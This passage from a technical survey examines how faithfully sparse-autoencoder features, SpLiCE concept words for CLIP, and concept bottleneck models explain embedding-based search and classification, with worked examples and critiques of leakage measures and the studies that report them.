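If q̂ and x̂ are the rebuilt vectors, without the residuals r and s, then multiplying out gives:

q·x = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢcⱼ(dᵢ·dⱼ) + b·(q̂ + x̂ − b) + q̂·s + r·x̂ + r·s

The double sum has one term for every pair of active features, one from the query and one from the document. If both texts activate the same feature and its direction has length 1, the term is aᵢcᵢ. Two different features also contribute unless their directions are at right angles. The term with b is a baseline that doesn't depend on any match between features. The last three terms contain a residual, so no feature name explains them. Dividing each term by the lengths of q and x gives its contribution to the cosine.

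Suppose someone searches for "when does fall start", and the SAE has b = 0 and only two features. Its direction for seasons is (1, 0, 0) and its direction for calendar dates is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The two subjects often occur together, so the directions overlap and their dot product is 0.6. The engine compares three vectors:

- The query is (2.6, 0.8, 1), which the SAE codes as 2 for seasons and 1 for dates, with a residual of (0, 0, 1).
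- A page about the September equinox is (2.2, 1.6, 2), with codes of 1 and 2 and a residual of (0, 0, 2).
- A page about autumn leaves is (2.6, 0.8, −0.5), with codes of 2 and 1 and a residual of (0, 0, −0.5).

| Term | Equinox page | Leaves page |
|---|---|---|
| Seasons in both | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Dates in both | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Seasons in query, dates in page | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Dates in query, seasons in page | 0.6 | 1.2 |
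| Residual | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Dot product | 9.0 | 6.9 |

The cosine is 0.92 for the equinox page and 0.86 for the leaves page, so the engine puts the equinox page first. But the named terms add up to 7.0 for the equinox page and 7.4 for the leaves page, so the equinox page is ahead only because of the residual. The explanation "this page matched on seasons and dates" would be true, but it isn't why the page came first. If the engine used the rebuilt vectors instead, the cosines would be 0.95 for the equinox page and 1.00 for the leaves page, and the leaves page would come first.

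A list of shared features would also omit the third and fourth rows, which supply a third of the equinox page's score.

### An SAE for a search encoder

Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, tried this on SimLM, a search encoder whose vectors have 768 numbers. They trained SAEs with 32 times that many features on 8.8 million passages and half a million queries from MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection for testing search engines. Depending on the version, 32 to 128 features are active per text on average.

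With 32 active features, the SAE left 19% of the variance unexplained, and with 128 it left 11%. Park and colleagues then ran searches with the rebuilt vectors. Their main measure, MRR@10, is the average score over all queries, where a query scores 1 if the right passage comes first, ½ if it comes second and so on down to tenth place. SimLM scored 0.411 with its own vectors, 0.328 with vectors rebuilt from 32 features and 0.371 with vectors rebuilt from 128.

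They also compared the two rankings directly, which is closer to a decision agreement test. The rank correlation was high, between 0.93 and 0.96 on two smaller sets of queries, but a correlation over a long list depends largely on passages too far down for searchers to see. The loss of up to a fifth of the MRR shows that the top of the list had changed.

Using more active features makes the SAE's vectors more accurate but the features harder to interpret. In a version of the intruder test, a language model was given nine passages that strongly activated a feature and one that didn't, and had to pick the odd one out. It was right 86% of the time with 32 active features, 76% with 128, and 46% for SimLM's raw coordinates, compared with 10% for guessing. Park and colleagues took their feature descriptions from the 32-feature SAE, a reasonable choice for readability, but that SAE also has the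 largest residual.

### How a feature gets its name

Tens of thousands of features are too many to name by hand, so researchers use language models to name them. Park and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini the 30 passages that activated a feature most, along with the strength of each activation, and asked for a description of one to eight words. O'Neill and colleagues used the five abstracts that activated a feature most and added some that didn't activate it, to show what the description should exclude.

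Strong examples show a feature most clearly, but a name based on them may not fit documents where the feature is weakly active, and weak activity can still contribute to a document's score. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead used ten active and ten inactive phrases drawn at random, which should give a name that fits typical cases better. Any name still has to be checked on new texts, as O'Neill and colleagues did. They found that names predicted activation less well as the SAEs grew, probably because finer features are harder to describe.

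Some features seem to follow a word more than a meaning, such as Park and colleagues' "Dual focus on bearded dragons and human beards" and "Varied meanings of 'fall' across contexts". Similarly, in O'Neill and colleagues' search tool, a query about "measurable signatures of stochasticity in star formation" activated "Signature change in cosmology" and "Measure problem in cosmology". Both are real topics in physics, but the query is about neither. Either the names are too narrow or the encoder mixes up different uses of a word, and we can't tell which from the names alone.

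### Whether people could use the names

Park and colleagues asked six graduate students in machine learning to pick out a passage from among ten, using only the names and strengths of its features. They correctly identified 94% of 600 passages. This suggests that the names contain a good deal of information about the text, although the other nine passages were random and often about unrelated subjects.

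In a second study, the students saw a query, two passages and the features of all three, and guessed which passage SimLM had ranked higher. They were right more than 90% of the time. But no group did the task without the features, and people can often guess which passage a search engine will prefer by reading both. The most informative pairs are those where SimLM ranked a passage marked irrelevant above one marked relevant, because judging by relevance should then give the wrong answer. The students got 92% of these right, which is some evidence that the features helped. However, the study marked every passage except the official answer as irrelevant, and some of those may also have been good answers.

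Before the students saw the feature strengths, Park and colleagues had multiplied each by log(N/(1 + n)), where N is the number of passages and n is how many of them activate the feature. This plays down common features. In a passage about prices in the 1960s, the feature "Definitions and concept distinctions in text" fell from 4.94 to 0, while "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960" rose from 0.90 to 5.80. The reweighted list is a fair summary of what is distinctive about a passage, but its strengths aren't shares of SimLM's score, because SimLM applies no such weights. Playing down a feature that is equally strong in every passage is reasonable, since it can't affect their order, but a common feature that is stronger in some passages than in others does affect the order.

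The same problem affects Park and colleagues' diagnosis of a failed search. For the query "which pathogen depends on living cells", SimLM gave a high rank to a passage about how organisms defend themselves and left the right passage, about viruses needing a host, out of its top 1,000. Park and colleagues attribute this to a feature for the immune system, which was active in the query and the wrong passage. That is plausible, but the listed features alone would put the right passage first. Multiplying the strengths of each feature that the query shares with a passage, then adding the products, gives about 34.5 for the right passage and 29.4 for the wrong one. The table also contains two features with the same name but different numbers, one in the query and one in the wrong passage. If they are the same feature, the wrong passage's total rises to about 37, which would put it first. The lists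 cover only the strongest features and use the altered weights, so these calculations don't refute the diagnosis. Removing the immune feature from the query and checking whether the right passage rises would test it, but Park and colleagues report no test in which they edited a feature.

### A search engine that uses the features

They avoided some of these difficulties by building a second search engine, Concept-Level Sparse Retrieval (CL-SR), that scores the features directly. It works like a keyword index, with features in place of words. For each feature, the index stores the passages that activate it. The engine encodes a new query, looks up its active features and gives each passage the score:

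Σ f(aᵢ) · g(cᵢ) · log(N/(1 + nᵢ))

The functions f and g level off as activations grow, so a single strong feature can't dominate the score. The function g also adjusts for passages with a high total activation. The formula adapts BM25, an older keyword search method.

The figures below compare this engine with the steps that lead to it. The third row sums only the products aᵢcᵢ, the terms that a list of shared features covers.

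| What the engine compares | MRR@10, 32 active features | MRR@10, 128 active features |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimLM vectors | 0.411 | 0.411 |
| Rebuilt vectors | 0.328 | 0.371 |
| Shared features, plain products | 0.274 | 0.316 |
| Shared features, CL-SR weights | 0.343 | 0.368 |

The second row omits the residual, and the third also omits the baseline, the pairs of different features, and some weak activations that the index drops to save space. The search gets worse at each step, so the terms that a list of shared features omits aren't negligible in practice. The last row regains much of the loss by weighting the features differently from SimLM. Park and colleagues tuned those weights on the same queries, which may make the results look slightly better than they should.

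CL-SR scored higher than BM25 (0.183), and its larger version also scored higher than SPLADE (0.340), a neural keyword method. On the 988 queries where BM25's first 1,000 results did not include the right passage, the larger CL-SR scored 0.143, SPLADE 0.106 and SimLM 0.185. The indexes for the two versions of CL-SR take up 0.57 and 1.27 GB, compared with 26 GB for SimLM's vectors.

An explanation of a CL-SR result has no residual, because the shared features make up the whole score, but the features' names could still be wrong. In a search for "when does the fall start", the engine matched the right passage partly on "Varied meanings of 'fall' across contexts", which could match a passage about falling objects equally well. Features such as "Solstices and equinoxes define seasonal cycles" must have distinguished the two passages. CL-SR is about a tenth less accurate than SimLM, but a searcher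 can add up its scores by hand. Those scores don't explain SimLM's results.

### Adding views of a document

A true explanation can also be too vague to help. *Xetrieval* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, May 2026) gives the example of a question about Marx's account of profit and a passage on surplus value. An ordinary SAE found two shared features, "Economic theory explanations with conceptual frameworks" and "Detailed explanations of concepts", which would fit thousands of other passages.

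Their method is meant to bring out more specific features by adding three views of each document. For each training document, a language model writes a summary, a description of the text's purpose, and a set of questions and answers, and the search encoder turns each of these into a vector. A small network then learns to predict these three vectors from the document's own vector, so no language model has to run to produce an explanation. An SAE trained on queries, documents and the generated texts decomposes all the vectors. The explanation lists every feature that is active in the query and in at least one of the document's four vectors.

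For the Marx passage, the list is "Capitalist employment and wage labor", "Surplus value and capitalist profit" and "Prices, wages, and income distribution". This describes the connection between the two texts much better. But the last two features were inactive in the passage's own vector, the only one the search engine compared with the query. Cai and colleagues reply that a zero in the code doesn't mean the vector has nothing in that direction. They are right, because the SAE sets all but its largest activations to zero. A test on the original vector could then show whether the direction matters to the score.

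They ran two such tests on seven datasets. Let P be the operation that keeps only the part of a vector lying along the listed features' directions. The two edited versions of the document are:

erased = x − P(x − b)

retained = b + P(x − b)

Erasing the listed features from the document lowered its similarity to the unchanged query on all seven datasets, and keeping only those features raised it. Both effects were larger than with an ordinary SAE. For features that were active in the document but not shared with the query, erasing them raised the similarity and keeping only them lowered it.

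A strength of the tests is that they edit the original vectors, and so include whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. They are weaker evidence that the names are correct. Suppose the query is (1, 0) and the document is (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.71. Erasing the first coordinate lowers the cosine to 0, and keeping only that coordinate raises it to 1, whatever the coordinate means. Any method that picks directions the document shares with the query should produce a similar pattern. The tests also erase or keep each list as a whole, so they can't show whether "surplus value" mattered or only its neighbours did.

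The comparison with the ordinary SAE isn't quite even either. Cai and colleagues used all the features that the ordinary SAE found in common, then took only the strongest from Xetrieval's longer list to keep the numbers equal. That selection would help almost any method.

They also found that the added vectors improve search. Summing the query's similarities to all four vectors, instead of using the document's own vector alone, raised the average score of the encoder e5-large from 61.5 to 64.2 out of 100. But this improvement makes the explanations harder to defend. If the added vectors change the ranking, they must bring out something that the original score gave too little weight, and a feature found only in them may explain the improved engine better than the original one. An engine that searched with all four vectors wouldn't have this problem.

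### Steering a search

Searchers can also use features to control their results. O'Neill and colleagues built a search tool for scientific papers with a slider for each feature of the query. Moving a slider by δ changes the query's dot product with a document by δ(d·x). If the feature is well named, the searcher should be able to predict which papers will rise in the results.

They tested this with 50 real queries in each of two fields. For each query, they set one active feature to zero and switched on an unrelated one. A language model then compared the old and new top ten papers and picked which of five named features had gone up or down. For comparison, another model rewrote the query to get the same effect. When the edited query had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the original, editing features was about 20% more accurate than rewriting.

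This experiment comes closest to the intervention test of all the search experiments described here, because the judge had to connect the change in results with a feature's name. But the researchers used only features whose names had already passed a strict check, so the result doesn't cover a typical feature. They also set the new feature to values of up to 5, whereas active features in their three main SAEs average between 0.05 and 0.13. The stronger edits probably produced vectors unlike those of any real query.

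Cosine similarity to the original query was also their only measure of side effects. It shows how far the query moved, but not what meaning it lost. In the equinox example, raising "dates" in the query by 1 adds 2.2 to the score of the leaves page. Of this, 1.0 comes from the page's own "dates" feature and 1.2 from "seasons", because the two directions overlap. A searcher who asked for more about dates would therefore also get more about seasons, and a cosine of 0.75 wouldn't reveal this. One would have to check how much the other features changed in the new results, and whether the papers still answered the original question.

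Cai and colleagues steered whole tasks instead of single queries. They used 30% of the queries to find the features that relevant pairs shared most often, then scaled those features up or down and searched with the remaining queries. Scaling them down made the results worse on most datasets, and scaling them up kept the results steady or improved them. Scaling up other features made the results worse. The exception was a collection of tweets, perhaps because its topics are too varied to share features. These searches used vectors rebuilt from the codes, without the residual. The experiment did not use the features' names to choose them or to judge the results, so it tests whether the features are useful for search, not whether their descriptions are true.

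### Choosing features by name

Jiang and colleagues, whose toolkit first appeared in December 2025, search by selecting features rather than editing them. Their SAE runs on the internal activations of the language model Llama 3.3 70B and has about 61,500 named features. A document's embedding records each feature's highest activation on any token in the document. A searcher describes a property, and the system finds features whose names match the description and ranks documents by how strongly they activate those features.

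The toolkit's SAE-based search works well for properties that a text has but doesn't mention. In one search for "model stuck in repetitive loop", a dense engine returned a text about loops, while the toolkit returned one that kept repeating the same French phrase. On six collections of 10,000 texts, the toolkit generally matched or beat the alternatives, including dense engines assisted by a language model. It did best on chat responses and similar data, which resemble its SAE's training data.

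The toolkit relies on its feature names more than the other systems do. If a name is wrong, the system picks the wrong feature and the search fails, so search accuracy is an indirect test of the names. Renaming the features based on suitable texts improved results on similar collections. But the toolkit can't explain why a dense engine returned a document, because its features describe how Llama processed the text, not what the search encoder's vector contains.

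Jiang and colleagues did run one intervention, on texts. In data used to train the language model Tulu-3, the toolkit linked features for maths, lists and mathematical notation in the questions to a feature for "hope" in the answers, because of the stock phrase "I hope it is correct". They wrote new questions that varied five features, including whether a question had several parts or involved a character, and counted how often Tulu-3 produced the phrase. Questions with several parts and a character triggered it, and so did some programming questions with the same two features. A related model without that training never used the phrase.

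Editing texts takes more work than moving a slider, and a rewritten text can change in unintended ways. But the edited text is one that somebody could have written, and the tester can read it to see what else changed. The same approach would work for testing Xetrieval's claim about Marx. A tester could cut the sentence on surplus value from the passage, encode the passage again, and check whether it drops further in the results than when a sentence of the same length on another topic is cut instead.

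## Image embeddings rewritten as named concepts

The SAEs for search encoders learned their features first, and language models named them afterwards. Methods for images can start from the names, because a model called CLIP represents pictures and words as vectors in the same space. A few words whose weighted vectors add up to a picture's vector then serve as a readable description of the picture. It is less clear that each word's weight measures the concept the word names. Researchers have debated this mostly in work on related models that make predictions only through named concepts.

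### CLIP's shared space

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and another for text. It learned from captioned images on the web. Training moved each image's vector towards its own caption's vector and away from other captions' vectors, so a photo of a camel and the words "a photo of a camel" should have similar vectors.

This lets people sort images into classes without training a classifier, which is called zero-shot classification. They encode texts such as "A photo of a camel" and "A photo of a kangaroo", then choose the one whose vector is closest to the image's.

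Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, describe an image's dense embedding by finding a few words whose vectors combine to rebuild it. Listing the embedding's similarity to every word in a dictionary would produce a very long list, and "beard", "moustache" and "barber" might all score highly for the same photo.

### How SpLiCE chooses its words

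The vocabulary comes from the captions of LAION-400M, the web image collection used to train most versions of CLIP. It consists of the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases, such as "birthday party". Bhalla and colleagues removed near-duplicate words (cosine similarity above 0.9) and phrases whose vectors were almost the same as the average of their two words' vectors.

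In practice, image vectors occupy one narrow cone of directions and text vectors another, so adding word vectors can't produce an image vector. The average cosine similarity is about 0.3 between two images or two captions, but close to 0 between an image and a caption. SpLiCE therefore subtracts the average image vector from each image and the average word vector from each word, then rescales the results to length 1. When Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the average image vector, they got words such as "flickr", "posed" and "pics", which suggests that subtracting it mostly removes the information that the input is a photo.

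For each image, SpLiCE then finds the weights w that minimise

‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ(w₁ + w₂ + …), with every weight at least 0

Here z is the centred image vector, and each column of C is the centred vector of one word. The first term favours a close match, and the second penalises every unit of weight, so most weights end up at exactly 0. Bhalla and colleagues usually set λ between 0.2 and 0.3, which leaves 5 to 20 words per image. The method needs no training, and its dictionary stays the same between runs, while an SAE's can change.

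The method bans negative weights to make the explanations easier to interpret. It isn't obvious what "minus tiger" would mean in a picture, and CLIP doesn't place opposites in opposite directions. Across 71 pairs of antonyms, the average cosine was 0.72 before centring and 0.14 after, whereas vectors pointing in opposite directions would have a cosine of −1. Allowing negative weights matched the image embedding slightly more closely but introduced words for things that weren't in the image.

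The method also assumes that CLIP adds concepts together. To test this, Bhalla and colleagues pasted two ImageNet pictures into one and tried to rebuild its vector as a weighted sum of the original pictures' vectors. The best weights were 0.48 and 0.45, close to a plain average, and the rebuilt vector had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the real one. This supports the assumption fairly well, but it leaves 42% of the real vector's squared length unexplained.

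### How much accuracy the words keep

To test zero-shot classification, Bhalla and colleagues turned the words back into a dense vector and compared it with the class names as usual.

| Dataset | Words per image | CLIP accuracy | SpLiCE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 20–35 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SUN397 | 20–35 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| STL10 | 20–35 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| VOC 2007 | 20–35 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
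| CIFAR100 | 512 | 0.750 | 0.768 |
| MIT States | 512 | 0.469 | 0.474 |
| ImageNet | 512 | 0.552 | 0.552 |

The last three rows show that the vocabulary can preserve CLIP's accuracy when the number of words doesn't have to be small. But 512 words is as many as the CLIP vector has numbers, and too many for anyone to read as an explanation. With 20 to 35 words, the loss in accuracy ranges from zero to nine points.

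Bhalla and colleagues trained classifiers on SpLiCE's weights, although *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) treats SpLiCE as a way to interpret vectors, not to train classifiers. On CIFAR100, the classifier scored 0.95 with 3, 6, 23 or 117 words per image, compared with 0.97 for one trained and tested on the dense vectors. On MIT States, it scored 0.88 with 4, 7 or 27 words, the same as with the dense vectors. Oddly, accuracy hardly depends on the number of words. Perhaps three words are enough to tell these classes apart, or perhaps the exact sizes of the weights carry information that the words don't.

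SpLiCE does much worse on reconstruction. The cosine similarity between the rebuilt and original vectors is often no higher than with a vocabulary of random directions. Bhalla and colleagues believe that the missing part is mostly meaningless "noise", which would explain why accuracy is preserved. But some of it clearly carries meaning. Many ImageNet classes are species whose names aren't in the vocabulary, such as the red-breasted merganser, and adding the class names raised accuracy significantly.

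### Finding accidental patterns in data

Averaging the concept weights over many images quickly summarizes a dataset, without labels or a downstream task. In CIFAR100, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman", while the only clothing words in the top 50 for "man" were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". Bhalla and colleagues then checked the images and found that at least 70 of the 600 in the "woman" class showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed. A classifier trained on this dataset might learn to associate swimwear with women.

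"Desert" had more weight for camels than for kangaroos. "Lilac flowers" was prominent for monarch butterflies in ImageNet, and nearly half of the monarch pictures in the validation set did contain purple flowers.

One can also act on such a finding by editing the concept weights. Waterbirds is a dataset built to mislead classifiers, in which most land birds appear against land backgrounds. A linear classifier on the SpLiCE weights recognised only 48% of waterbirds pictured on land. Setting the weights for "bamboo", "forest", "hiking" and similar words to zero raised this to 60%, while accuracy for land birds on land fell from 98% to 97%. These words pass the intervention test as a group.

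A wrong word does little harm in this kind of work, because the developer looks at the pictures and discards it. If nobody checks the pictures, the error remains. For the class "kimono", "doll" was the seventh most common concept, although every picture was of a real person. The word is an interesting clue to how CLIP associates kimonos with dolls, but it is false as a description of any of those pictures.

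### What a weight on "beard" measures

SpLiCE fits all the weights together, so a word's weight depends on the rest of the vocabulary, much as a word's position on a POLAR scale depends on the other scales. Suppose the directions are (1, 0) for "beard" and (0, 1) for "man", and a photo has the vector (0.6, 0.8). With λ = 0.2, SpLiCE gives "beard" a weight of 0.4 and "man" 0.6. If "lumberjack" is added to the vocabulary with the direction (0.6, 0.8), SpLiCE gives it a weight of 0.8 and sets the other two to zero, because using one word incurs a smaller penalty than using two. The weight on "beard" is now zero even though the photo, which hasn't changed, still shows a beard.

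Bhalla and colleagues notice this effect when they explain that SpLiCE rarely uses adjectives because "lemon" is a shorter way to say "yellow" and "fruit". A concept can therefore have zero weight even when it is present in the picture. It can also have a positive weight when it is absent, as the dolls illustrate. CLIP also responds to writing in images, so a barber's sign might produce some weight on "beard" even with no face in the picture.

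In a user study, people rated SpLiCE's words as more relevant to images and more informative than those from two other methods. This is evidence that the words are usually sensible. But people judge the words against the image, and can't tell from it whether the numbers attached to them mean what they seem to mean.

An experiment with photos of celebrities comes closer to testing this. Removing the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" lowered a zero-shot classifier's accuracy at detecting glasses from 0.88 to 0.69, while its accuracy on gender only fell from 0.97 to 0.96. The weights for these words evidently carry much of the information about glasses. If half the faces had glasses, guessing would score 0.50, so 0.69 would mean that other words still indicated glasses. For a classifier trained on the weights, gender accuracy fell further, from 0.89 to 0.85, which suggests that the classifier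 had also been using the weight on "glasses" to predict gender.

### Models that predict through named concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, one network predicts named concepts from the image, such as "black wings" and "medium-sized", and a second part, the head, predicts the answer from those concepts alone. The usual test is to identify birds from 200 species using 112 such concepts. A person who sees that the model has got a concept wrong can correct it, which is called an intervention, and the head then makes a new prediction.

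The two parts can train separately, with the head learning from the true concept labels. More often they train together on the loss

λ × (error on the concepts) + (error on the task)

With a small λ, predicting the species correctly reduces the loss more than predicting the concepts correctly. The model can do both if the concept values carry extra information about the species, which is called leakage.

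*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates leakage with two yes/no concepts, c₁ and c₂, and a task whose answer y is 1 if either concept is true. When the head was trained separately and received only 0s and 1s, the predictions for c₁ clustered near 0 and 1, apart from some uncertain cases. When the parts were trained together with λ = 1, the predictions for c₁ also varied with c₂ and y. With λ = 0.01, they resembled y more than c₁.

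The numbers in this example are made up, but show how it works:

| True c₁ | True c₂ | Predicted c₁ | Answer y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.5 for "yes", every prediction of c₁ is correct. But the head can output 1 whenever the value for c₁ exceeds 0.2, without using c₂. A reader of the second row would think the model predicted a probable "no" for c₁ and based its answer on c₂, but the answer came from the 0.40 for c₁.

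The head relies on an inaccurate concept value to answer correctly. If a person replaces 0.40 with the true value, 0, the head changes its answer from 1 to 0, which is wrong. With all four rows equally common, this correction lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%.

### Measures of leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, I(a; b), which is how much knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b. The uncertainty itself is the entropy, H(b). If ĉᵢ is the predicted value of concept i, their score for leakage from the task is

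CTLᵢ = [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y), or 0 if this is negative

If each concept in the example is true half the time, the true value of c₁ removes 38% of the uncertainty about y. The predicted value removes all of it, so the score is the difference, 0.62. A second score, ICL, compares how much two predicted concepts reveal about each other with how much the true concepts do. The true concepts are unrelated here, but the predicted c₁ values of 0.02 and 0.40 also reveal c₂. If the prediction of c₂ is exactly 0 or 1, the ICL score is 0.41.

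They compared these scores with the accuracy lost when a person replaces every concept with its true value. Across eight datasets, the correlation with this loss was 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL and 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL. An older measure's correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82, and the measure also indicated leakage in models designed to have none. Both new scores had their weakest correlation on photographs of skin lesions, so they are useful as warnings but can't replace correcting the concepts and checking the outcome.

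Leakage barely shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. On one set of artificial images, two models each scored 100% on both the concepts and the task. When their predicted concepts were replaced with the true ones, one model's task accuracy stayed the same and the other's fell by 67 percentage points.

Raw unbounded scores leaked more than probabilities because they have more room for extra information. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a linear head for a nonlinear task increased it in 7 of 9. In both cases, the network had to encode extra information in the scores to make up for what the concepts or the head couldn't supply.

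Concept embedding models represent each concept with a whole vector, which leaves the most room for information beyond the named concept. On the bird task, removing up to 90% of the concepts has almost no effect on these models' accuracy, a strong sign that their predictions don't depend on what the names describe. Stronger training on the concepts also made each vector more informative about the other concepts. Parisini and colleagues conclude that such models may be unsuitable for high-risk uses.

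Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure something slightly different:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Leakage is the information that predicted concepts add about the answer when all the true concepts are already known. The estimate comes from training two classifiers, one with the predicted concepts and one without. On artificial data with controlled leakage, the estimate mostly rose and fell as it should, but it was sometimes negative, which is impossible for actual leakage.

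The two approaches give different results on the OR example. This measure detects information that the whole list of concepts lacks, so it is 0 here, where the true concepts fully determine the answer. The CTL score is 0.62 because it detects information that is stored under the wrong name. An auditor would want to know about both, since a model's explanation can be false even when its list of concepts is complete.

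SpLiCE hasn't been tested this way, but the risk is similar. Parisini and colleagues warn that concept scores from CLIP may carry extra information about the task in their exact values. A simple check would be to replace each SpLiCE weight with "present" or "absent" and retrain the classifier. If accuracy on CIFAR100 with three words fell well below 0.95, the original classifier had needed more than the words alone.

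### Why the bottleneck doesn't hold

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), traces leakage to the training objective, which requires each value to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from carrying other information. In principle, the part of the model labelled "beard" could encode the whole image and still predict beards perfectly.

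They tested this by hiding a factor from the list of concepts and measuring how much the model's internal values revealed about it beyond what the true concepts did. In one dataset, the model had to identify an object's shape, and the hidden factor was the object's position along a horizontal axis.

| Model | Uncertainty about the hidden factor removed | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training on concepts | 35.0% | 100.0% |
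| Concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% |
| Concept embedding | 43.2% | 100.0% |
| Their remedy, weak | 10.7% | 92.7% |
| Their remedy, medium | 6.7% | 46.0% |
| Their remedy, strong | 0.0% | 24.9% |

The ordinary bottleneck model kept most of the hidden information, and the concept embedding model kept more of it than a model trained without the concepts. Models even kept information that was irrelevant to the task, such as the object's vertical position.

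The remedy adds a penalty that pulls each value towards a fixed number, 3 if the concept is true and −3 if it is false. Because the penalty discourages any variation around those numbers, the values have little room to carry other information. Accuracy drops sharply in the table because the listed concepts describe little about shape. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this isn't a defect, since the lost accuracy came from information that the model shouldn't have been using. That is reasonable if the concepts must explain every prediction, but a model that is right a quarter of the time is of little use to someone who mainly needs the predictions.

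The remedy reduced accuracy less on photographs, partly because it removed less hidden information. On the bird task, the strong version reduced hidden information from 3.8% to 2.4% and accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%. On CIFAR-10, a set of everyday photos, hidden information fell only from 18.5% to 17.6%. Removing leakage seems to be much harder in a network that processes natural images than in a laboratory case.

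### What hard yes/no concepts prevent

A cruder remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to the head. In the OR example, 0.02 and 0.40 both become 0, so the head can no longer distinguish them and has to use c₂. The network may still hold extra information internally, but the rounding stops it from affecting the decision.

Sources disagree on whether this ends leakage. Parisini and colleagues say that hard models have none by construction, while Makonnen and colleagues cite 2021 work by Mahinpei and others in which hard concepts still leaked, though less. Part of the disagreement is probably about definitions, because Parisini and colleagues only call a model hard if its head also trained separately, on true labels. A head trained on the network's own answers can learn to use the network's errors, which a head trained on true labels can't do. For example, if the network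 wrongly answers "beard" for clean-shaven men in dark scarves, that answer carries some information about scarves that the head can use.

However, it will still act on the false answer. Rounding doesn't make a yes answer correct or show that it came from the right part of the picture. The yes/no answers in question-based text embeddings have the same weakness. Rounding does let anyone reproduce the decision from the listed answers and the head's weights, and then check the answers one at a time.

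Rounding also can't supply a missing concept. In the shape task, two models that predict from rounded concepts reached an accuracy of only 24.2%.

### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, starts from these incomplete concept lists. Labelling concepts is expensive, and it is hard to know in advance which ones a task will need. A language model can suggest them, but the resulting concept-based models still tend to be less accurate than opaque ones. When the listed concepts aren't enough to determine the answer, an accurate model must also use information from outside the list.

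The main experiment uses the bird task with only 22 of the 112 attributes. One model's head was trained on the true labels of those 22 attributes, which leaves little opportunity for leakage. The other model, a hybrid, adds 500 unnamed values that can encode any information. The hybrid identified 73.3% of the birds and the first model 47.6%. They predicted the concepts about equally well, with AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939.

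By default, correcting a hybrid's concepts tends to have little effect on its predictions, because the unnamed values already contain the information needed for the task. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds to the training loss the task error when all the named concepts have their true values. The model then learns to use the named values for the concepts and the unnamed values for everything else. After this training, correcting the concepts improved the hybrid's predictions, and with enough corrections it was more accurate than the first model with all of its concepts corrected.

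Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" if it meets two conditions. The extra part must contain what the image reveals about the answer beyond the concepts, and each concept's own information must stay in the place where a person would correct it. The new loss term provably produces the first condition if the second already holds. It is hypothesized to encourage the second as well, because networks tend to learn simple solutions and using the supplied concept is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. In support of this, an ordinary network that was not trained to predict concepts began to respond to corrections when it was trained with the term.

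The results were similar on four other datasets, but two had complications. On one with 717 classes and about 20 images in each, training also switched off 75% of the unnamed values at random to stop them memorising individual images. On another, with 9 of 85 animal attributes, some models had no separate place for the extra information, so it leaked into the concepts. Correcting a concept overwrote this information, so these models became less accurate as people made corrections.

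This convincingly answers the claim that leakage always ruins interventions. It also shows that "leakage" refers to two different things. One is a value labeled "beard" that encodes something else, which misleads the reader. The other is information carried by the hybrid's 500 extra values. These have no labels to mislead anyone, so they are closer to an SAE's residual, which is unexplained but not hidden.

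### Whether an auditor could accept a partial explanation

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a leaky model's partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage explains no better when the list of concepts is incomplete. The more accurate model is therefore preferable.

Twenty-two attributes can't fully explain why a bird belongs to a particular species, whichever model uses them. But if a model has only those 22 values to work with, they and the head's weights fully explain its decision, even when it is wrong. In the hybrid, the same values may explain only a small part of the decision. The two models' accuracies imply that they disagree on at least a quarter of the images, and on those images the simpler model's reasons can't explain the hybrid's decision.

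Espinosa Zarlenga offers evidence that the hybrid uses concepts much as the simpler model does. For each species, the five largest weights in each model's head had 4.3 concepts in common on average. Two copies of the simpler model with different random starts shared 4.5, and a hybrid without the new loss term shared only 2.0 with the simpler model. But large weights don't show how much of a decision the concepts explain. For example, if five named concepts each contribute 1 to a score and 500 unnamed values each contribute 0.02, the unnamed values supply two-thirds of the score.

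An auditor could ask how much of a score comes from the named concepts and how much from the unnamed values, since the head is linear. Suppose a model approves a case when its score exceeds 2. If the named concepts contribute 2.5 and the unnamed values 0.3, the concepts alone are enough for approval. If the figures are 1.0 and 1.8, they aren't, and listing them as the reasons would be misleading. The auditor could also measure how much the decisions depend on the unnamed values by replacing those values with their averages and counting how many decisions change.

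A fairly large number might be fine for a bird guide, but a US lender couldn't accept even one refusal in which the unnamed part was a principal reason.

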